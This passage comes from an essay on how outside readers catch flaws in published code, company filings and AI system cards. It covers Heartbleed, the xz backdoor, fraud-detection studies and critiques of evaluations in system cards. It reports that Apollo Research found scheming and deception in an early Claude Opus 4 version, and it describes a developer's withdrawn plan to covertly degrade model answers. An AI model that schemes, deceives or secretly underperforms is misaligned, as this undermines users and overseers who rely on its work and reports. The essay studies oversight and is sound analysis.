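Henson was one reviewer on one occasion, and he may have been unlucky. An experiment published in 2013 gives a better idea of what to expect. Researchers hired 30 developers to manually review the code of a small web application with seven known security flaws of three well-known types. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience did not necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so even the best reviewers' reports would have needed checking.

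These conditions were favourable because the program was small and the developers knew they were looking for security flaws and were paid to do it. A group of them should catch much more than one alone, according to the detection formula in the previous section, but only one person reviewed the heartbeat code.

In ordinary work, code reviewers often don't think about security. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on in code review, only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where security matters. Once the researchers raised it, 111 said that they always consider it. In a related experiment, many developers who had overlooked a flaw found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 participants still could not. A hint about what to look for can therefore help a lot, but it doesn't replace skill. In the invented case of Tern, a reader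 told to check which product Larkfield tested would search for "filter" and reach page 140 in a minute.

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law, the idea that more eyes make code safer, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They compared the number of developers who had changed each file with the security flaws that people later found. Meneely's dissertation reports that files changed by many developers were more likely to have flaws, the opposite of what Linus's law implies. Of 10,454 files that developers had changed over 16 months, 284 later turned out to be vulnerable. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4 percent were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the others.

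One interpretation is that having many developers causes flaws, because developers who change a file without coordinating get in each other's way. But a large, central file will probably attract more developers, more mistakes and more people hunting for flaws, whether or not the developers coordinate. The study also counted people who changed the code, and somebody who adds a feature isn't necessarily checking the rest of the file. The study is good evidence that a busy project isn't automatically safe, but much weaker evidence about what an independent reader would add.

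### How long flaws last and who finds them

Another way to measure review is by how long flaws survive it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. They estimated when each flaw had entered the code by tracing the lines its repair changed through the project's records. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose entry dates were already known. Individual estimates could be years off, but the average was only 117 days too high, so the study relies on averages.

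The average vulnerability lasted about four years, counting only those that were eventually found. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, about seven in OpenSSL, and nearly nine in a network tool called Tcpdump. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for 828 days, less than a third of that project's average.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that flaws disappear at a steady rate. With a mean of 1,501 days, the share that people find and repair within t days is

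1 − e^(−t/1501)

or about 22 percent in the first year, then 22 percent of the remainder in the second, and so on. A flaw that has been there for five years is about as likely to come to light in the next twelve months as one that is a month old. Years of public availability are therefore weak evidence that a piece of code is sound.

The average age of the flaws that developers repaired also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers introduce flaws at least as fast as they repair them than that they are making fewer new mistakes and working through a backlog of old ones. The second explanation would be good news, but it should have changed the mix of old and young flaws, and the researchers found that the distribution kept its shape while its average grew.

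The record of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is similar. In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, curl's lead developer reviewed the project's first 30 security flaws and found that they had lasted 2,100 days on average, or about 30 releases each. He considered each one fairly obvious once somebody had pointed it out. As far as he could tell, people had seldom found them by reading the code. Typically, somebody ran into a problem while using curl and discovered the flaw while looking for the cause.

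The best evidence that a few diligent people can do most of the work is *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021). It identified 2,193 people and organisations who reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and the software of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. About 20 percent of these reporters made 80 percent of the reports. Reporting was less concentrated for Apache, where it took 41 percent of the reporters to produce 59 percent of the reports.

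But the membership of this small group kept changing. In a typical year, about half of the people who reported flaws in Linux or Mozilla's software had never done so before, and even Linux's ten most productive reporters typically stayed active for only about three years. They also tended to specialize. Of the 18 people who had reported more than 20 flaws in Linux, 13 concentrated on a single category. Linux can rely on specialists who soon leave because new ones keep emerging from a large crowd. Surely far fewer people can judge both a biological weapons test and a cybersecurity test in a system card, and if two or three of them lose interest, there may be nobody to replace them.

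### Money, and a project it missed

Funding came quickly after Heartbleed. Kamp remarked that IT security "is a game you can win only by losing first". The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with contributions from large technology companies. According to the foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the initiative paid two of OpenSSL's main developers, including Henson, and enabled the team to meet for the first time in 15 years. Wheeler wrote that the OpenSSL project had since improved.

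Kamp warned at the time that many other projects were just as short of money and staff. One such project was xz, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In the early 2020s a single overstretched volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan offered help, contributed useful code for about two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have given its owner control of many Linux servers.

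About five weeks later a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He investigated the delay, found the backdoor and warned the public. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, so his investigation probably prevented a disaster. Freund was not auditing xz, and he found the backdoor because he could see the software running. Reading the public code might not have helped him, because the attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the packages prepared for release.

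Giving somebody the job of watching can fail too, as a case that became public in September 2025 shows. A certificate is a digital document that lets a computer confirm that it has reached the real version of a site or service. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and public logs record them so that website owners can spot any they did not request. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the American company that runs a popular internet service there. One of these certificates could have helped an attacker impersonate Cloudflare's service on computers that trusted Fina.

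The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare had an obvious interest in looking for them. It offered customers alerts about unexpected certificates, but the alerts did not cover numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1, and Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains because they produced too much noise. It learned of the problem only after outsiders discussed it online. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Unlike Heartbleed, the certificates took no rare skill to spot. Anyone could have found them by searching the logs for the right address, but for well over a year nobody who did so raised the alarm.

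### What AI review has found

In 2025 and 2026, companies and independent researchers used AI models to search for flaws in widely used open-source code, including OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. The models found many serious flaws, some more than twenty years old. Programmers had long been free to read this code, and experts had audited some of it.

This is probably the strongest evidence of how little careful reading published code used to get. The flaws could be found in material that had been public all along, so the main obstacle was the amount of expert attention needed, which AI models have reduced dramatically. Flaws may therefore last for less time than Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. But attackers can use the same models, and someone still has to confirm and repair each flaw. The maintainers of some projects have complained about a flood of plausible but false reports.

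Cheap reading should help with AI developers' documents as well, though it can't recover what a developer left out.

### How far a system card is like published code

The software record fits the theory in several ways. Publishing code did not ensure that anyone read it, even when thousands of companies depended on it. People and tools that used similar methods missed the same flaw. A missing check was harder to notice than a faulty line, much as a reader of a system card may not notice that the developer never ran a particular test. But a few skilled outsiders found many of the worst problems.

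Checking a system card should be easier in some respects than checking OpenSSL. A card has perhaps 200 pages, compared with OpenSSL's 430,000 lines of code, and only a few companies publish cards for frontier models. These cards also attract far more interest than an encryption library did in 2012, so one from a leading developer is unlikely to go two years with only two careful readers.

The biggest difference is that outsiders can run published code, which lets them settle disputes. After Heartbleed became public, it was unclear whether attackers could use it to extract a website's secret key. Cloudflare set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to try, and The Register reported within days that two people had succeeded. The security researcher who doubts Larkfield's 98 percent can send requests to Tern but can't look inside it, and Larkfield may change it before anyone else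 repeats her work. A model that anyone can download is closer to published code, though its developer may still keep the training data and test records private.

With open-source software, the code people read is normally the code their computers run. The backdoor in xz is a rare exception, and readers of the public code had little chance of finding it. A system card is always separate from the system it describes, so a reader can study all of it and still not know whether it is accurate.

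Errors in code are also easier to prove. Once Mehta had pointed out the missing check, nobody could seriously argue that OpenSSL was better without it, but two competent reviewers could disagree indefinitely about Anthropic's judgement that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic of a system card also has to persuade the model's developer to act, whereas a programmer who loses patience with a project can repair the code herself or start a separate version, as the developers of the OpenBSD operating system did with LibreSSL after Heartbleed.

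Finally, people reviewing software have more time. A flaw in OpenSSL was still worth finding after seven years because people were still using the code. A developer may replace a frontier model after six months. If outsiders found problems in system cards at the average rate for the 11 software projects, they would have found about 11 percent of the problems by then. The real rate could be much higher, since the documents are short and AI models can help read them. But most of the checking has to happen within weeks of release to help the people using the model.

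## Who reads company filings, and what happens when nobody does?

Every company whose shares trade on an American exchange must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The report, called a 10-K, covers the company's business, risks and accounts, and the SEC posts it on EDGAR, a free public website. As with a system card, the company writes the report about itself, and even someone who reads every page can't check the inventory figures by counting the goods in the warehouse.

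EDGAR's server logs every request, so researchers can estimate how many people open a filing. They have also studied what happens to companies that lose some of their expert readers.

### How many people open an annual report?

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined EDGAR's logs for 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after filing, meaning that day and the next, according to Advisor Perspectives' commentary *Who Reads Financial Reports?*. The median company got nine requests on the first day. Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally don't study a company's business before buying its shares.

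To count people, the researchers first had to remove robots, the programs that copy filings in bulk. According to their data page at the University of Notre Dame, they discard requests from self-identified web crawlers, requests for index pages, failed requests and incomplete records. Most robots probably don't identify themselves, so the researchers also exclude any address that downloads 50 or more filings in a day. This reduces more than 15 billion log entries to about 220 million daily totals for individual filings.

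The limit of 50 is a judgement call, since an analyst might exceed it on a busy day and a less active robot might stay below it. Ryans's *Using the EDGAR log file data set* compared three ways of telling people from robots. The methods agreed on 96 percent of users, but their counts for sample annual reports differed by up to 27 percent. An error of that size would change 28 requests to about 21 or 36, which is still very few.

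A bigger problem is that the logs miss anyone who reads the report elsewhere. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, point out that investors can also use a company's website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg, a data service popular with professionals. The true number of early readers must be higher than the logs show, perhaps much higher for a famous company. But General Electric's finance chief said in 2015 that people had downloaded its 2013 annual report from its website only 800 times in a year, even though 40 percent of its shareholders were individual investors, according to Advisor Perspectives. Some of the people who downloaded the report may not have read it.

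Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2014), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, studied all traffic on EDGAR from 2008 to 2011. The average user came only a few times a quarter, but a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. Traffic was higher around earnings announcements and takeovers, when a company's shares had done badly, and when a company had to correct its past accounts. Much of the reading therefore happens when people already have a reason to look, so an early warning probably depends on the small group that reads all the time.

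### What a few readers can do for other investors

Low readership matters less than it seems because most shareholders can benefit from a filing without reading it. They buy and sell at the market price, and a few skilled readers with enough money can move that price. Suppose a hedge fund reads a 10-K and notices that a company has counted sales that its customers may never pay for. The fund sells its shares, and the price falls. A retired teacher who buys shares the next day pays less, without having heard of the problem.

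This is the strongest argument for relying on a small informed minority. Company filings may need far fewer readers than Schwartz and Wilde's dryer shop did, because how much money the readers can trade with matters much more than how many of them there are.

The EDGAR logs contain some evidence that this happens. Drake and colleagues found that reading filings on EDGAR helps share prices reflect news about earnings. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements*, studied announcements from 2003 to 2016. When more people had downloaded a company's filings beforehand, its earnings surprised the market less and its share price drifted less afterwards.

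Hedge funds that read filings also seem to earn higher returns. *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?* (Crane, Crotty and Umar, 2018) matched internet addresses in the logs to 557 hedge funds. Funds that opened at least one filing in a month earned more the next month than funds that opened none. The difference was about 1.5 percent a year after adjusting for common sources of return. The quarter of funds that read most did better by 1.73 percent.

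Good funds may just be more likely to read filings, so Crane and colleagues compared each fund with itself. They found that a fund did better after periods in which it had opened filings. Funds also earned more when the shares they had read about did well. A later version, *Hedge Funds and Public Information Acquisition*, compared trades made by the same fund in the same quarter and found them more profitable when the fund had also opened filings.

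But the funds may not have gotten their ideas from the filings. News about a company often followed after they opened its reports, including bankruptcies, changes in credit rating and legal action. Crane and colleagues think the funds already had private information and used the public documents to make sense of it.

The reader's skill matters too. Drake, Johnson and colleagues found in *Is There Information Content in Information Acquisition?* (2020) that downloads of a company's filings by hedge funds and investment banks predicted its performance better than downloads by ordinary investors did.

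Prices can take months to catch up with what readers of filings know. Li and Sun (2019) estimated how many IP addresses would normally look up each company's filings, given its size, trading volume, analyst coverage and volatility, then looked for companies that attracted more. An investor who bought shares in the 10 percent of companies with the highest interest relative to expectations and sold the 10 percent with the lowest would have earned an extra 0.6 to 0.8 percent a month. The pattern lasted for two quarters. It was much weaker when the researchers gave large companies more weight, so the delay seems to mainly affect shareholders in small ones. Grossman and Stiglitz would predict some delay, since readers who gained nothing would stop reading.

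### What happens when a company loses an analyst

Hedge funds usually keep their findings to themselves, but many financial analysts publish theirs. These analysts typically work for brokerages, which trade shares for investors, and they write reports, forecast earnings and question managers on conference calls. Analyst coverage, the number of analysts who regularly follow a company, may be thirty for a large company and is zero for many small ones.

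Analysts choose which companies to follow and tend to prefer large, well-run ones, so it is hard to learn what analysts achieve by comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few. Economists therefore looked for cases where a company lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to the company. This happens when a brokerage closes its research department, or when two brokerages merge and no longer need two people covering the same company.

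*Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) gives the example of Paine Webber and Kidder Peabody, which merged at the end of 1994. Both had followed the same 257 companies. Together they employed 109 analysts, and the merged firm kept 53.

The researchers then compared the companies that lost an analyst with companies that didn't:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here A is the average result for companies that lost an analyst, C is the average for the others, and 0 and 1 stand for the years before and after the loss. Suppose a measure of dubious accounting rises by 5 points in the first group and 3 in the second. Something that affected both groups, such as a recession, probably caused the shared 3 points, and the loss of the analyst accounts for the other 2.

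Irani and Oesch applied this method to 13 mergers and 1,179 companies. They looked at accruals, the part of a company's earnings that does not correspond to cash already received or paid. Ordinary sales on credit create accruals, but managers have discretion over them and can use them to make a year look better than it was. The researchers predicted each company's normal level from others in its industry and treated a large difference in either direction as a sign of poorer reporting. After companies lost about one analyst, this difference grew by 12 percent of a standard deviation.

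The effect came from companies with less coverage, although even these had about 12 analysts on average. Losing one analyst made no clear difference at companies with about 30. The effect also appeared only at companies with weak governance, such as those whose rules protected managers from takeovers. Outside scrutiny seems to matter most at companies with poor internal checks, and these may be the least likely to invite it.

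Simply comparing companies with different numbers of analysts would have been misleading. When Irani and Oesch did this, the companies with more analysts had slightly worse reporting.

Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, measured what analyst coverage was worth to investors. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 American brokerages closed their research departments, ending 4,429 cases of an analyst following a company. On the day of the news, the companies' shares fell by between 0.45 and 1.12 percent, depending on the benchmark, and had not recovered a month later. Small investors sold, and institutions, which have other sources of information, bought. Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012) later confirmed the fall in prices with three natural experiments. This evidence suggests that ordinary investors value analyst coverage, but not necessarily that analysts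 make managers behave better.

*Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (Chen, Harford and Lin, 2014) provides more direct evidence on managers. It studied 46 brokerage closures and mergers that affected 1,340 companies, which typically lost one of about 13 analysts. CEO pay at these companies rose by 10.8 percent relative to similar companies. When they announced takeovers, their shares did about 1.3 percentage points worse over five days than before, and the chance of a negative reaction rose by 9 percentage points. Investors also seemed to expect managers to waste money, since they valued an extra dollar of the company's cash at 33 cents less than before, and at 59 cents less if the company had about five analysts. Most of these effects came from companies that already had few analysts and faced little competition.

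Chen and colleagues also confirmed Yu's 2008 finding that companies followed by more analysts manipulate their earnings less. In Yu's data, the effect was stronger when the analysts were experienced or worked for top brokerages.

But analysts can also encourage bad behaviour, because managers want to meet their forecasts. A manager might cut useful research spending to reach this quarter's target. Irani and Oesch (2014), in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, found that after losing an analyst, companies relied more on dubious accruals and less on changes to their real activities to improve their results. Chen and colleagues found that both kinds of manipulation increased, so the evidence on real activities conflicts. If Irani and Oesch are right, some companies that look honest under scrutiny are manipulating their results in ways that analysts are less likely to notice.

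Overall, these studies are encouraging, because they show that a handful of outside analysts can discipline a powerful company, affecting what managers pay themselves and how they keep their accounts. But losing one of five analysts evidently does harm, and losing one of a dozen can still matter. If system cards work in a similar way, a developer with one or two serious outside readers would benefit considerably from a third.

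### Enron had plenty of analysts

Enron was a Texas energy company and one of the largest corporations in the United States. It hid debts, exaggerated its profits and went bankrupt in December 2001. More than a dozen analysts followed it, and most still recommended buying its shares that October.

Many of those analysts worked for banks that did business with Enron or wanted to. Banks could earn large fees by arranging a company's share sales, loans and takeovers, and the company could give that work to a bank whose analyst was friendlier. According to congressional investigators, Merrill Lynch replaced an analyst in 1998 after his lukewarm rating annoyed Enron's executives. His successor soon raised the rating. Merrill denied trading a good rating for business.

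Analysts who covered companies other than Enron faced such pressure too. Kelly and Ljungqvist describe earlier research suggesting that analysts who expect a company to do badly often stop covering it, because a "sell" rating might upset a banking client or cost them access to the company's managers. They also explain that investors don't pay for each report, so brokerages fund research from account fees, trading commissions and other parts of the business, including investment banking. An analyst therefore has to satisfy other people besides those who rely on the research, and those other people may matter more.

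If 15 analysts each had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, there would be a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of them noticed it. But an analyst who notices the flaw and keeps quiet doesn't help expose it, and neither does one who avoids looking because an unwelcome answer would be bad for business. When their employers all want the same client, the analysts tend to miss or keep quiet about the same flaws, even if they have completely different skills.

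A third-party evaluator of AI models can face the same temptation if it needs a developer's permission to do its work and hopes to be invited back. The number of evaluators who examined a model doesn't show how many could criticise it without risking future access.

### Who exposes fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off Enron's exposure. It doesn't credit Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the Enron whistleblower, because events were already forcing the scandal into the open when she came forward.

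This was one of 216 cases in their study. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and then removed cases that judges had dismissed or that looked frivolous. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the problem. They call these cases frauds, but the companies settled out of court, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

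According to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the company's own governance revealed the problem in 64 of the cases. Others did so in the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
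| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The figure for short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, is less certain than the others. Short sellers seldom identify themselves, so the researchers looked for unusually large bets against a company before its fraud became public.

The disclosure system exists mainly to inform shareholders and the SEC, but together they exposed only a tenth of these frauds. In a summary of the research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) stressed that no kind of detector accounted for more than 20 percent, and that the United States relies on a range of people who complement one another. This record is hard to use as an argument for relying on a few verifiers, because although each case needed only one person or organisation to start the exposure, nobody could have known in advance which one.

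Employees, industry regulators and analysts have an advantage in finding fraud because they come across relevant information in their normal work, while short sellers and lawyers have to search for it among much that is irrelevant. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Larkfield's engineers are in the same position as these employees because they know about Tern's filter without having to look for it.

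The advantage of inside information disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Outsiders apparently find big cases worth investigating. Journalists' share also rose to 24 percent, probably because a reporter can become famous by exposing a giant company but not an obscure one. This is somewhat reassuring for frontier AI, since the leading developers are famous.

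People who expose fraud are often worse off for it. Among employees who gave their names, 82 percent said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they wouldn't do it again. Auditors who exposed fraud were more likely to lose the client. Analysts who did so were no more likely to be promoted than their peers, though they were less likely to be demoted. Only journalists clearly benefited, by moving to better jobs.

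Financial rewards can change this. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15 and 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare cases in the study, compared with 14 percent in other industries, and successful claimants received $46.7 million on average. An engineer at Larkfield who revealed that the 98 percent figure was misleading would get no similar reward, unless perhaps the government had bought Tern relying on that figure.

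### How much fraud stays hidden?

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many others went undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that number using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the world's largest accounting firms. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully, as did investors and the press.

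Suppose that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, in a share F of each group. In normal times people detect a fraction d of frauds, and under the extra scrutiny they detect a larger fraction, D. The proportion of companies caught is then F × d in the ordinary group and F × D among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown F:

(F × d) / (F × D) = d / D

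If, hypothetically, 3 percent of ordinary companies and 9 percent of Andersen's clients were caught committing fraud, d/D would be one third. D, the share of frauds detected among Andersen's clients, can't be more than 1, so d, the share detected among ordinary companies, can't be more than one third. The method therefore gives a minimum for the share of fraud that stays hidden.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck and colleagues, 2023) concludes that people detect only about one third of corporate frauds in normal times. Depending on the definition of fraud, the share ranges from 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors detect to 52 percent for misconduct that leads to SEC enforcement. The paper estimates that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

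The main weakness is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the additional cases came from additional fraud, and people normally detect more than a third of frauds. The researchers checked for differences in industry, region and other characteristics, and their results held up, but they couldn't observe honesty directly.

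Detecting even half of all frauds would be a poor result for such an expensive system. Large American companies have paid auditors, a regulator that can punish them, analysts, investigative reporters and shareholders who can sue. Outside verifiers of AI developers have much less support. But 90 percent of large companies apparently don't commit fraud in a given year, and fear of exposure may be part of the reason. A detection rate doesn't include the frauds that scrutiny prevented.

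### Who profits from finding a flaw?

The biggest difference between company filings and system cards is probably that an investor can make money from bad news. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference. She needs neither a grant nor the company's cooperation to spend months on its accounts, hire a former employee of one of its suppliers to explain them, and publish what she finds to make the price fall faster.

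A reader who finds an error in a system card can rarely profit by betting against the developer's shares. If the shares don't trade publicly, she can't bet against them. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but it earns so much from advertising that an error in one model card would hardly affect its share price.

Relying on short sellers also has problems. They can profit by spreading false rumours about an honest company, and they lose money if they bet against a company too early, even when they are right about it. More importantly for AI, they look for problems that will reduce a company's value. If Tern helps criminals attack a hospital and nobody can hold Larkfield responsible, Larkfield's profits may not suffer, and an investor would have no financial reason to look for the flaw.

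## Who reads system cards, and what have they caught?

EDGAR's logs give a rough idea of how many people open a company's annual report. There seems to be no public equivalent for system cards. A developer could count a card's downloads from its website, but that wouldn't show how many people read past the summary. We can observe only the readers who write about the cards. Others surely exist, such as engineers at rival companies and staff at large customers, but what they notice rarely reaches anyone else.

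### The regular readers

Only a few people regularly publish criticism of system cards. Mowshowitz reviews the cards for most major models in a newsletter. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, posts shorter technical comments. Until 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on their safety practices. Some academics also study the cards, including a Norwegian group that compared cards from three companies in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Reporters at outlets such as Fortune usually cover one surprising passage and the reactions to it.

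System cards are long. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, has 244 pages, according to a wiki about it called *Overview*. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 came out the same month and is the subject of a commentary titled *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and the September card for version 5.1 of both has more than 200. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has about 120.

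Reading those four cards from 2026 once, without checking anything, would take about 20 hours, assuming 300 words a page and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Anthropic also published cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in that period, which makes six in less than five months. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra appeared two days after the sixth card, and Anthropic had another ready in November.

The cards also cover too many subjects for one expert. *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages* counts nine areas of risk or capability, each with its own methods, and suggests that each could be a separate paper. In the June card, the alignment tests take up about 120 pages and cybersecurity about a dozen.

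To judge a single claim, a reader has to find the test behind it, check which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, and work out what score would have changed the developer's conclusion. It also helps to read the previous card. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did too well on one biology test for that test to rule out danger any longer. When it published results for Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on the same test and did not mention its earlier doubts. Stein-Perlman noticed the omission, but someone who had read only the newer card could not have.

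Even a very dedicated reader skips parts of a long system card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card, Mowshowitz admitted that at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". By September the reviews had become so frequent that the one for version 5.1, Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, focused on what had changed and covered the whole card in about 4,500 words. This is a sensible way to save time, but if everyone skipped a mistaken passage in June and Anthropic repeated it in September, probably nobody would check it then either. Mowshowitz also advised readers who found the post confusing to ask an AI model, and listed Fable first.

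### Results that don't support the conclusion

In 2025 Stein-Perlman examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented their tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced a second website devoted to such tests. Stein-Perlman said that, as far as he knew, it was "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals".

He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. The companies published scores and stated that their models were not too dangerous, but usually did not explain how they got from the scores to that conclusion.

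OpenAI's biology tests for its o3 model are a good example. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biological risk as "high" if the model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the verge of this level but had not reached it. It cited results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting as evidence. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum for it to be of much further use. On the other three, OpenAI's model matched or clearly beat human experts.

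Most readers would conclude from these results that o3 might well have reached the high level. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, since answering an expert's questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. But it did not explain its reasoning or name a result that would have changed its mind, so outsiders could not check its judgement.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that the scores were too low because the companies had not gotten the best performance out of their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can produce a rise this large, since a model that solves a task 15 percent of the time will solve it at least once in eight independent tries about 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73). Users can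 often try several times and keep the best answer, so the higher score may be the better guide to what they can do with the model.

Comparing two organisations' published scores revealed another discrepancy. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't say why. If METR's score was higher only because it had set the model up better, Anthropic's 0.24 greatly understated what Sonnet 3.7 could do.

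Greenblatt made a related complaint about the late-2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent research that those tests could no longer show it was below the company's threshold, so Anthropic relied instead on a survey of its own employees. The model would count as below the threshold if most of them thought it could not replace a junior researcher and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

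But a majority is the wrong standard for ruling out a dangerous capability. Suppose Anthropic had asked 20 employees and five had said the model could do a junior researcher's job. The model would pass easily, yet if a quarter of the people who work with it every day believe it has a dangerous capability, there must be a fair chance that they are right. Some of the others may not have used it long enough to know. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to lower the threshold, publish the exact questions and survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two.

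He also found gaps elsewhere in the card. Anthropic gave no threshold for cybersecurity. For the more serious of its two biological thresholds, it seemed to rely mainly on one trial of how much the model's written advice helped people, and the result was very close to the limit.

Greenblatt nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was probably below all the relevant thresholds, and thought the company was probably evaluating its models better than its competitors were. His confidence came largely from other evidence, including METR's results and the assumption that the model was not a huge advance on its predecessors. He would have been much less sure from the card alone. A card's conclusion can therefore be right even when the card gives outsiders little reason to believe it, and the next card with the same gaps may be wrong.

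The Claude Opus 4 card had a different kind of gap, as it lacked results from Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, for the finished model. Apollo had tested an early version for Anthropic and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the model's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which it then reduced. Anthropic judged from similar tests of its own that the finished model behaved roughly in line with other models.

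A reader who had audited computer systems objected that auditors normally repeat their checks after a repair. The reader added that one obvious fault can take up the auditors' time and hide subtler ones, so Apollo might have found something quite different in the repaired version. Another reader replied that Opus 4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a quick repair and an honest account of it were reasonable.

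All of these flaws were visible in published documents, and Anthropic itself disclosed Apollo's advice. The critics needed patience, some technical knowledge and a good memory of earlier cards. But in most cases they could show only that a conclusion lacked support, and a developer can ignore that more easily than proof that the conclusion is false.

### One paragraph in the Fable 5 card

Outside readers had their fastest success in June 2026. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately made the model less useful for certain work on building advanced AI, such as designing the infrastructure for training large models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced the original passage. When a question about cybersecurity or biology triggers a safeguard, a weaker model takes over and the user is told. For AI development, Fable 5 would keep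 answering, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answers without telling the user, for example by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

Willison credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the passage. Others spotted it too. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted it 52 minutes after somebody posted Anthropic's card there.

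The reaction was furious. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted both researchers who opposed Anthropic's closed approach to AI and safety experts who usually sided with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would know.

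Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. Besides rewriting the passage on AI development, it corrected its description of one chart, the model's name on several others, and the setting at which Fable 5 performed best in a test of running a business. In the list, Anthropic doesn't say who found these smaller errors.

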